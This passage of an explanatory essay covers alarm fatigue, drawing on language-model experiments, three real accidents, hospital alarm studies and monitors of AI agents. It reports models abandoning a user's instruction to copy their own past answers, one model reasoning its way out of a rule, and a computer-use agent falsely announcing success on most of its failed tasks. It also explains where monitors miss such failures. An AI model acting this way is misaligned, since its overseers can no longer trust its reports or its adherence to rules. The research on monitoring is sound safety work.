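Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested a simple version of this conflict in 13 models. In one case, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU", and asked another question. After three such exchanges, only six of the models followed instructions of this kind more than half the time. Averaged over all history lengths, the rate of following them ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for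 Llama 3.3 70B, and a model's general ability didn't predict its rate.

Models followed the instruction more often when it called for longer, more varied answers. Across all models, the average rate was 27% when the instruction called for a fixed word or phrase, and 43% when it called for a full answer, such as a translation or a piece of code. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further tasks. When the models had to sort each question into a category and reply with one word, they followed the instruction 43% of the time, only slightly more than the 39% for "USA". When they had to write a few sentences about a random animal or place, they followed it 57% to 69% of the time. Varying the answer therefore seems to have mattered more than reading the question carefully.

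This result also suggests that distance from the instruction isn't the main cause, since the models obeyed more often when longer answers put more text between the instruction and the final question. But distance can also be a problem by itself. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) deals with agents that overlook a safety constraint because a long history separates it from the current task, even if nothing in that history contradicts it.

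An alarm log could easily take the form that did worst in these tests. If an agent closes each alarm with the words "false alarm, no action", the log will contain fifty identical answers after fifty alarms. The agent may then close the next one more by copying those answers than by estimating the alarm's precision. Models in the repeated choices that Horowitz and Plonsky studied followed the latest payoff, but a model can copy its own past answers without any payoffs, even if nobody checked whether those answers were right.

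Following the pattern is sometimes reasonable. A user who accepts 50 French translations after asking for Russian may have stopped caring about the language. After 43 such exchanges, one reasoning model, Hermes-4 70B, reread the request for Russian, found that all the earlier answers were in French, concluded that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and answered in French. An agent could explain away a rule about alarms in the same way, by treating its history of ignoring them as evidence of what its supervisor wants. That history would support the inference only if the supervisor had seen the agent close the alarms and knew the risks of closing them.

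In another case, Hermes-4 explained that it should correct its earlier errors and say "USA", but then answered "EU". Reasoning still helped a lot on average. On the tasks with full answers, it raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.2 followed the instruction from 57% to 92%, and in which Hermes-4 did so from 4% to 60%.

Claude Opus 4.6 also followed instructions to give a fixed phrase more often when they matched its training, as with "The earth is round", than when they contradicted it (87% vs. 6% of the time). A safety rule that agrees with a model's trained values may therefore last longer than an arbitrary one. However, these were artificial conversations about harmless matters, and Opus's gap narrowed to one percentage point with full answers instead of fixed phrases.

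Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the earlier answers had been forced. Five then followed the instruction more often, and Gemma-3 12B improved the most, from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, possibly because of the small number of trials.

### False alarms before a real one

None of these experiments gave a model a series of false alarms followed by a real one. The only direct test appears to be a pilot by the research project Failure-First. It used five scenarios and one very small model, and did not test the model without the false alarms for comparison, so it supports no conclusion about alarm fatigue in language models.

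A controlled test would keep the final alarm the same and vary what came before it. One group of models might see 20 alarms that someone had checked and found false, a second might see 20 that the agent had dismissed without checking, and a third might see an equally long history with no alarms. If checked false alarms weakened the response, the model might be estimating precision, as nurses do. If unchecked dismissals weakened it just as much, the model would be treating its own past dismissals as evidence that the alarms were false. The final alarm would also need to be worth answering even at the lower precision, since otherwise ignoring it could be correct.

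Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied part of this question by having three small models use a tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations grew as failures became rarer, from short answers to an average of 28 words at a 5% failure rate, then settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Other ways of asking gave different patterns. The length of an explanation is also weak evidence of whether a model would act on a warning.

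*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested whether models can use a check on a source they have reason to doubt. A scorekeeper reports which of two options pays. The reports may later reverse, either because the payoffs have switched or because the scorekeeper has started lying. More reports can't show which happened, but one verified result can, because a scorekeeper that starts lying in this game lies every time.

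The two largest models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost always recognized a lie when the verified result exposed one, but they often called the scorekeeper a liar even when the result showed it was honest. When the payoffs and reports had never changed, Qwen still did this 38% of the time and Llama 26%. These are older models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer agents may do better. But if an agent makes the same error with a sensor, confirming that an alarm was real may not be enough to restore the agent's trust in the sensor.

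## When discounting becomes catastrophic

Suppose the pump-room operator answers only half of the detector's alarms. The harm this does depends on five quantities, multiplied together:

expected harm = real hazards × share that raise an alarm × share of those alarms discounted × chance that no later safeguard acts × loss

An alarm counts as discounted here if the operator responds too late or not at all. The formula leaves out hazards that raise no alarm, because no change in the operator's behavior would catch them.

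If each hour counts as a separate case, the pump room has about 8.8 leaks a year, and 90% of them set off the alarm. An operator who ignores half of those alarms leaves about 3.9 leaks a year unchecked. If an automatic valve stops 19 leaks in every 20, only about 0.2 of those get through, costing about $3,500 a year at $18,000 per leak. Skipping half of the checks saves about $6,700 a year, which is more than the leaks cost. Without the valve, the ignored leaks would cost about $71,000 a year.

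Discounting an alarm can therefore do little harm for years because one of the five factors is close to zero, then become disastrous when that factor rises, even if the alarm sounds the same as before.

### What makes the product large

The formula gives an average, but if one unchecked leak would destroy the plant, the operator needs to know the chance of at least one. At 0.2 unchecked leaks a year, that chance is about 18% in one year and 86% over ten.

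A backup makes it safer to discount an alarm only if the backup still works when the alarm is ignored. The $3,500 figure assumes that the valve fails independently, one time in 20. But suppose the valve takes its signal from the same detector, and silencing the detector also disconnects the valve. Then the valve fails every time the operator silences an alarm, and the expected harm is 20 times as large. Human backups can fail in a similar way, because people who expect a machine to catch a problem tend to watch less closely.

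The base rate may also change after someone sets the weight. If corrosion made leaks ten times more common, the operator's discount would cost $35,000 a year instead of $3,500 and would no longer be worthwhile. Yet the number of alarms would rise by only about 15%, because most would still be false. An operator who judged the danger by how often the alarm sounded could easily miss the change.

Discounting is also more dangerous when it covers all of a sensor's alarms instead of only the weaker ones. An operator who can see the readings might ignore only those below 75.8 units, which would remove about 90% of the false alarms and 29% of the real ones. Muting the detector removes every alarm, including one at 100 units, which is about 97% likely to be a leak on the bell curves used earlier.

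Finally, somebody may benefit from the noise. A burglar can rattle a door every night until the owner switches off the alarm, then break in. The past false alarms are a poor guide to whether the next alarm is real, because the burglar chose when the false ones would stop. In Canale's simulated company, a flood of harmless new programs hid most of the malicious ones by accident, and an intruder might cause such a flood on purpose. An insider can also benefit, such as a manager who wants to keep a plant running and finds a noisy sensor a convenient excuse.

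### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

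| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
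| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't included crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. As a result, although the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, the system didn't recognize an emergency, and so had no alarm to discount, for another 4.4 seconds.

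When Uber's driving system did recognize the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. It did this whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the system gave no alert when the second began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. Engineers set this discount in advance, and the car did not learn it from experience.

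The engineers had reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded with its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute any of these to false alarms. But waiting to see whether an alarm persists, as the Dutch nurses did, delays the response, and in Tempe the wait used one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. The rule imposed this delay only in emergencies that needed hard braking, when the car had the least time to respond.

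Even so, the one-second delay alone probably made little difference. Another rule allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely, and the software capped braking at about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. With 1.2 seconds left, braking within that cap could no longer prevent the collision. If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would have sounded an alert and begun to slow gently one second earlier, about when the operator looked up anyway.

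The braking rules mattered more together than separately. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the cap from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit at 30 mph or more. To make the impact much less severe, Uber would have had to remove the delay, allow braking even when it could only soften a crash, and let braking build up faster.

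The backup failed because the operator was not paying attention, which none of these rules explains. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

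Uber's design was safe only if operators were nearly always ready to take over. On this trip, the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so at a random moment the chance that the backup would fail was about a third. Uber had some warning, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the video from inside its cars.

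Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

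Uber had removed the suppression by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The revised system braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe, and its braking could build up four times as fast. It kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, each car had two operators again, and a camera triggered a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

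Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after these changes, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. Its report therefore doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, revised software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. With that much warning, a one-second delay might not have been fatal.

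### The Washington Metro collision

The Washington Metro had five days to respond to its alarm, compared with about a second in Tempe. On June 22, 2009, a train near Fort Totten station ran into the back of a stopped train, and nine people died. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how thousands of routine alarms had obscured the fault.

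The Metro located its trains by dividing the track into about 3,000 sections, called track circuits. Equipment at one end of each section sent an electrical signal along the rails to the other end. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the circuit registered a train whenever the signal didn't arrive. A circuit that wrongly registered a train would stop other trains unnecessarily, but one that failed to register a train could let the next train run into it.

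The control center's software raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that appeared occupied with no train there, and about 3,000 for circuits that appeared vacant with a train on them. Together they averaged one every 76 seconds. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms. A common cause was "bobbing", in which a circuit flickers between vacant and occupied when no train is present. Because bobbing was so frequent, the Metro classed both kinds of alarm as minor. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it.

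The circuit at the crash site, B2-304, had been bobbing on and off since December 2007. On June 17, 2009, a crew replaced one of its parts and turned up the power of its transmitter. From then on, a stray signal inside the equipment imitated the signal from an empty track, and the circuit failed to detect almost every train. Most trains lost their speed commands as they crossed the section, but coasted through it and picked up new ones on the other side. On June 22, a train that had entered slowly came to a stop inside the section. The control system registered an empty track and sent the next train a 55 mph speed command. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

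The repair had changed what an alarm from B2-304 was likely to mean. Before June 17, the circuit detected trains but sometimes also registered one that wasn't there. Afterwards, nearly every passing train revealed a fault that could kill people, but the Metro still classified the alarms as "minor". By giving both kinds of alarm the same low priority, the Metro also ignored that they could prevent different losses. Even if both kinds had been equally unreliable, it should have put the alarms about undetected trains first.

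Counting alarms by circuit might have exposed the change. If the 100 worst circuits had produced all 3,000 of the weekly alarms about undetected trains, each would have averaged 30 a week. With a hypothetical 100 trains a day crossing it, B2-304 would have raised about 500 in five days. But the software deleted each alarm separately, and the symbol on the controllers' screens went back to normal whenever the circuit seemed to be working.

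The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. That is reasonable, but the automatic deletion could have hidden the fault even from a controller who wasn't desensitized. The investigators also found it unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, and the screens weren't meant to prevent an imminent collision. The alarms were more useful as evidence, over several days, that someone should close the section and test it.

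Other people had a chance to find the fault. The crew that replaced the part noticed the bobbing and reported it, but nobody acted on the repair order before the collision. Technicians who tested the circuit soon after the replacement also saw it bobbing, but didn't tell the maintenance desk. Train operators didn't report losing their speed commands in the section, because brief losses were common. These were supposed to be separate safeguards, but they failed together because everyone was used to the same kinds of malfunction.

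The Metro had also had a much clearer warning in 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains. Two operators had to brake by hand and stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of a collision. Engineers then told technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well as the end, and wrote a program that searched the records for undetected trains. None of the technicians investigators interviewed in 2009 knew about the 2005 test procedure. Managers said that staff ran the program at least monthly, but the Metro had no records of those runs.

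For this reason, the NTSB gave two probable causes, the faulty equipment and the Metro's failure to make sure its technicians used the improved test. It listed poor monitoring of the train control system only as a contributing factor. Answering the alarms might have prevented the collision, but a proper test on June 17 would have too. When the Metro tested 1,482 circuits later that year, it found the same kind of interference in 82 of them, and in eight the interference was strong enough to need correction.

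### The Soviet missile warning

Sometimes disbelieving an alarm prevents a catastrophe. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the warning to his superiors. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017), he doubted it because his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, not a handful of missiles, and because the system was fairly new and he didn't fully trust it. He held the warning back and checked for a computer malfunction. He couldn't be sure he was right until 23 minutes had passed. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

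The warning showed only five missiles, which was evidence that it was false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing only five would then make the odds of a real attack 50 times lower. The small number gave Petrov a reason to doubt this particular warning, beyond his general distrust of the new system. A warning of hundreds of missiles would have been much harder to dismiss.

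He also had to consider what a false report might do. The harm from believing alarms has a formula of its own:

expected harm = false alarms × share believed × chance that nobody stops the response × loss from responding

Petrov later said that if he had reported an attack, nobody would have contradicted him. If so, a mistaken report would have faced no further check before the Soviet leaders decided whether to retaliate, and retaliation could have started a nuclear war. Promptly reporting a real attack would have given the leaders more time to shelter or strike back, but it would not have stopped missiles already in the air, so it would have averted much less harm than the missiles would have done. By the cost-loss rule, a response this dangerous is justified only if the alarm is very likely to be real.

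| Condition | Tempe | Washington Metro | Soviet warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, whether he ignored a real attack or reported a false one |
| Shared or missing backup | Distracted operator, no alert, Volvo's braking off | Controllers, technicians and train operators all used to faults | More evidence might still arrive, but he expected no check on a false report |
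| Changed base rate | No sign of it, though Uber had removed the second operator | Yes, after the repair on June 17 | Possibly, at a tense point in the Cold War |
| Whole channel discounted | Yes, for one second, in every emergency that needed hard braking | Yes, both kinds of alarm | No, he judged this warning largely by its size |
| Someone who benefits from noise | No sign of it | No attacker, but ignoring the alarms kept trains moving | An attacker would have gained if officers had learned to disbelieve warnings |

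An agent has to compare the harm of ignoring a real alarm with the harm of responding to a false one, and can't decide just by counting how many of these conditions are present. The possible loss was by far the largest in 1983, yet disbelief was right because responding to a false warning risked a loss of the same size. In the two accidents, responding to a false alarm would have risked much less. Braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision, a real but much smaller harm, and the car could have alerted its operator with little risk of harm. Closing the section of track at Fort Totten for a proper test would have delayed some trains.

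## Remedies that make alarms more informative

An agent has less reason to discount a sensor whose alarms are usually right, so one remedy is to improve the alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, whereas a better sensor or a second source of evidence can reduce both. In the pump room, a threshold high enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% lowers the hit rate from 90% to 64%. Another remedy is better only if it catches more than 64% of leaks in time, at the same false-alarm rate.

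### Raising the threshold

When a hazard develops gradually, raising an alarm's threshold makes it sound later as well as less often. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (2012) that a hospital monitor with higher limits would alert staff later in a patient's decline. Higher limits might also prevent few of the false alarms caused by faulty readings, because a disturbed sensor can give an impossible value, such as a negative blood pressure, that lies far outside any sensible limit.

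*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in three small language models that sometimes repeat themselves until they reach their length limit. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes, to raise an alarm before the repetition starts. They set each threshold by the share of healthy responses that could trigger a false alarm. The table shows when the simplest probes typically gave their first alarm, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time.

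| Limit on false alarms | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 253 tokens before the repetition | 368 before | 57 after |
| 5% | 172 before | 137 before | 108 after |
| 1% | 38 after | 250 after | 300 after |

Even with the 1% limit, the probes raised an alarm in 89% to 98% of the repetitive responses. But most of those alarms came after the repetition had started, too late to prevent it.

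### Waiting for the signal to persist

Another common rule is to sound the alarm only if the signal lasts, as Uber's software did in Tempe when it suppressed braking for a second. In hospitals, a short delay can remove many alarms, because low blood-oxygen readings often correct themselves. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which delays of 15 and 19 seconds cut oxygen alarms by 50% and 70%. These counts don't show how many patients needed help during the delay.

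*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a 2015 competition to write programs that suppress false alarms for five dangerous heart rhythms. The winners removed 88% of the false alarms, but also 8% of the real ones. When the programs could wait for 30 more seconds of data, the winners removed 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the real ones.

Suppose 88.8% of the alarms were false, as in the San Francisco intensive care units. Out of 1,000 alarms, the faster method would keep 103 of the 112 real ones and 107 false ones. The slower method would keep 111 real ones and 178 false ones. Waiting would therefore keep about eight more real alarms, but the other 103 would reach the nurse half a minute later, including any for a stopped heart, which is one of the five rhythms.

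When De Negri and colleagues tested a persistence rule that required 16 or 64 suspicious tokens in a row, the typical first alarm came no earlier. In principle, such a rule could make warnings earlier, because isolated spikes no longer trigger an alarm and the designer can lower the threshold without getting more false alarms. With the lower thresholds, the probes did mark more of the tokens just before the repetition, but the alarm still had to wait for an unbroken run. For one Mistral probe, requiring 64 tokens delayed the typical first alarm from 44 to 80 tokens after the repetition started.

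### Alarms that state a likelihood

A graded alarm tells the operator how likely the hazard is. The pump-room detector could have three lights instead of one buzzer:

| Light | Reading (units) | Real alarms per 100,000 readings | False alarms per 100,000 readings | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 66.4 to 75.8 | 26 | about 4,500 | 0.6% |
| Orange | 75.8 to 84.2 | 33 | about 460 | 7% |
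| Red | above 84.2 | 31 | about 31 | 50% |

The detector catches as many leaks as before, and the operator now knows which alarms to check first. But operators may take a yellow alarm to mean that they don't need to check at all. Only about 1 yellow alarm in 170 is real, but checking one costs $30 and saves about $105 on average. An operator who ignored them all would miss 26 of the 90 leaks that the detector catches.

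The stated likelihoods also have to be accurate. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, designed a system that labels hospital alarms with an estimate of how likely they are to be false. It bases the estimate on the sensor's battery, the state of the electrodes, whether the patient has left the bed, and whether the patient has changed position. The system weights all four equally, although a low battery and a patient turning over are unlikely to be equally good evidence of a false alarm. A patient having a seizure also moves, so one of these clues could lower the priority of a real emergency.

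Fernandes and colleagues tested the system only in a simulated unit with four patients. To find out whether its estimates are calibrated, they would need to collect many alarms with the same estimate, such as a 75% chance of being false, and see whether about three-quarters of them were false.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the plant installs a second detector in the pump room, also with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the alarm sounds only when both detect gas. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

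hit rate = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If 1 in 1,000 readings comes from a leak, every 100,000 readings produce 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 1.8% to about 24%. To get the same false-alarm rate from a single detector, the designer would have to raise its threshold until it caught only 55% of leaks.

The pair still misses nine leaks that the first detector alone would have caught. At $18,000 each, those leaks cost $162,000, while the rule saves about 4,750 checks, so it is worthwhile only if a check costs more than about $34. At $30, the operator would do slightly better to check every alarm from the first detector and use the second to set the order of the checks.

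Combining detectors' readings works better than combining their alarms. Averaging two independent readings reduces random variation by a factor of √2, which raises d′ from 2.93 to 4.14. The designer can then set a threshold that gives a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, both better than the single detector's.

All these gains shrink if the detectors give false alarms for the same reasons. Solvent fumes that set off one gas detector will probably set off another beside it. The table shows the precision of the "both must sound" rule when some of each detector's false alarms come from causes that always set off both.

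| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Combined false-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 readings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 250 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 700 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1,160 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2,560 | 3.1% |
| All | 5% | 4,995 | 1.6% |

If even a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both gas detectors, the pair's precision falls by more than half. If all of them do, the pair does worse than one detector, because it misses more leaks and removes no false alarms. The plant would probably gain more from a pressure gauge on the pipe than from a second gas detector.

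Hospital monitors already have several kinds of sensor that can be checked against each other. A patient's movement can make the heart trace look like ventricular fibrillation, but a pulse in the finger or an artery shows that the heart is still pumping. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an algorithm that checked heart-rhythm alarms against blood pressure and removed 59.7% of the false ones. It also removed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but no other true alarms.

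Bitan and colleagues programmed five combined alarms into the monitors of a ten-bed heart surgery unit and tracked them for 85 days. About 80% of the alarms for a fast heart rhythm with falling blood pressure were real, as were 81% of those for shock caused by a failing left ventricle. But only one of the 24 alarms for tamponade, in which fluid presses on the heart, was real, even though that alarm required four signs. Infusions and badly leveled equipment had distorted one of the pressure readings, and real cases were so rare that a few such faults were enough to make false alarms outnumber them.

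The researchers counted 13 missed events across the five alarms. They relied on staff to report misses, so there may have been more. They also left out patients who lacked the required sensors, such as a pressure line in an artery. Some of these patients had the same heart problems, which the alarms couldn't detect without those sensors.

### Whether patients fared better

Most hospital trials of alarm reduction have counted alarms rather than measured patients' health. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies from intensive care. In one, nurses adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15%, and alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43%. In another, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. The review cites a meta-analysis that found only a small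 overall effect on alarm frequency. Because the studies rarely measured patient outcomes, Ferreira and colleagues caution against concluding that patients were safer.

Staff don't necessarily feel less alarm fatigue either. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default alarm limits in an intensive care unit and gave nurses standard training, but concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

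Even a large fall in false alarms can be hard to interpret. Yousefinya and colleagues observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on alarm settings and sensors. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, but true alarms rose from 141 to 262. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the new settings may have caught more problems. Staff responded effectively to 47% of all alarms, up from 39%, but the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245 because there were fewer alarms. The study didn't measure whether patients did better.

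Another approach is to keep the same alarms but improve how they reach the nurse. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018) had 16 nurses work on a simulated 20-bed ward, where each cared for five mannequins in two 90-minute sessions. Each nurse got 30 alarms per session, three of them important. In one session, the nurses wore a smartwatch that vibrated at each alarm and showed the patient's room and vital signs. With the watch, their median time to reach the bedside after an important alarm fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes.

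This doesn't show that the watch helped nurses tell important alarms from unimportant ones, because their median response time to the unimportant alarms fell by a similar proportion, from 3.62 to 1.58 minutes. Without the watch, the alarms sounded only at the bedside, so nurses may have responded faster with it partly because they learned of the alarms sooner. Four nurses became slower, including three of the four who had been fastest without the watch. McFarlane, who worked for the monitor manufacturer Philips, and colleagues suggest that the watch disrupted these nurses' usual strategies. The patients were mannequins, so the experiment couldn't show an effect on health.

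Some studies have measured patients' outcomes, but they added monitoring to ordinary wards rather than reducing existing alarms. *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards* lists a 2010 study of 5,959 patients in which monitoring was associated with a fall in intensive care transfers from 2.1% to 1.1%, and in serious events from 0.34% to 0.12%. The monitors gave about four alerts per patient per day, compared with 187 audible alarms per bed in the San Francisco units. A smaller 2006 study, with about three alerts a day, found almost no difference in serious events (58% without monitors, 56% with them). Monitoring with few alarms can therefore help patients, but a low alarm count doesn't guarantee a benefit.

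### Alarms with a guaranteed limit

For AI agents, researchers have built alarms with a statistical limit on the false-alarm rate. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and announced success in 64 of those failures.

CURA is a separate monitor that looks for signs of trouble, such as unusually long outputs, phrases like "not working", and unexpected changes on the screen. At each step, it combines six signs into a score S, which is higher when the run looks riskier, and updates a running total:

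new total = max(0, old total + S − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 for a 10% limit on false alarms. If every step scored 1.5, the total would grow by 1 at each step and the alarm would sound at step 17. A single odd step has little effect, because ordinary steps bring the total back down.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that had not been used to build the monitor. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it for as long as a statistical test could rule out a false-alarm rate above a chosen limit. For 95% confidence that the true rate is within a 10% limit, for example, no more than four of 100 runs may set off the alarm. The method needs no failed runs, but at the same confidence level it needs at least 29 successful ones to establish a 10% limit and 299 to establish a 1% limit, even if none of them sets off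 the alarm.

| Limit on false alarms | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

The stricter, higher thresholds probably show longer warnings because they catch failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. Raising the threshold can't make the warning earlier in any one run, since the total can't reach a higher threshold before a lower one.

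In a stricter test on new runs, CURA caught 41% of failures at the 10% limit, compared with 34% for alarms based only on the amount of text or the number of steps. But at the 5% limit, it caught 24%, slightly fewer than the 27% caught by the alarm based on the amount of text.

The guarantee doesn't cover misses. At the 10% limit, CURA missed more than half of the failures, including all those in document and media-player tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly and confidently claimed success.

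It also doesn't cover precision, the share of alarms that are real. About 61% of CURA's alarms at that limit were real, but only because a fifth of the runs failed. If one run in 1,000 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of the alarms would be real, and whoever received them would have the same reason as the pump-room operator to discount them.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether acting on the alarms improved the results. Using the 20% limit, they had a stronger model step in when the alarm sounded. It stepped in on 38 of 70 tasks that the agent had failed before, and 23 of the 70 now succeeded. But the alarm had also flagged 46 successful runs, and 8 of those tasks failed when the researchers reran them in the same way, so the net gain was 15 tasks. Luck may account for part of both changes, since an agent's results can vary between attempts at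 the same task.

### When conditions change

Calibration works only while safe situations resemble those used to set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. They advise recalibrating after such a change, using successful runs from the new system. A chemical plant might likewise have to recalibrate its gas detectors after switching to a new solvent.

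An alarm can also stay within its false-alarm limit while becoming much less useful. De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on two kinds of prompt not used in training or calibration. With the limit set at 5%, fewer than 1% of healthy responses set off an alarm. But the share of first alarms that came before the repetition fell from 59% to 20% for the simplest Llama probe, and from 26% to 12% for the simplest Mistral probe. A team that tracked only the false-alarm rate would have thought the probes had improved. To notice the drop in early alarms, it would have needed examples of real failures with known starting points.

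### Ranking the alarms most likely to be false

When false and real alarms have similar scores, a second model may separate them using other information. Yan and colleagues trained one to rank alarms about language-model agents by how likely they were to be false. They used positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on a few examples known to belong to one group and a larger, unsorted mixture. The known examples were 40 agent runs that someone had verified as safe, and the mixture was the monitor's alarms.

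The verified safe runs had not triggered the monitor, but every false alarm is a safe run that did. A model trained only to separate the verified runs from the alarms would therefore learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues adjusted the safe examples to look more like runs that trigger alarms, and reduced the training pressure to treat plausible false alarms as unsafe. They then trained a single model on the rankings that several such models agreed on, and refined its ranking using similarities among the alarms.

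The main test had 510 alarms. Of the 27 that the method ranked highest, an average of 22.67 were false alarms. The top 27 contained 18 false alarms when ranked by a small general-purpose language model that judged each alarm afresh, 17 when ranked by the best rival positive-unlabeled method, and 12 when ranked by the monitors' own scores, which is about as many as picking at random would give.

In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the method found 94 false alarms in the top 5% of its list, compared with 66 for the same competing positive-unlabeled method. But that top 5% contained about 200 alarms, so software that closed them all automatically would have discarded over 100 real warnings. Yan and colleagues intend the list only for human review, and the original alarms stay in force until a person has examined them.

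The best order for reviewing alarms depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who wants to learn why the monitor makes mistakes should start with the alarms most likely to be false. A team trying to prevent harm in limited time should start with the alarms that could lead to the largest losses, then review the rest from most to least likely to be real.

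## Remedies that limit what the agent may ignore

An agent can still give a good alarm too little weight, so designers may want to restrict what it can ignore. The right restriction depends on why the agent discounts the alarm. For example, forbidding a model to close serious alerts guards against its bad judgment, but doesn't help when a reviewer is too tired to read them.

### Fixed rules for serious alerts

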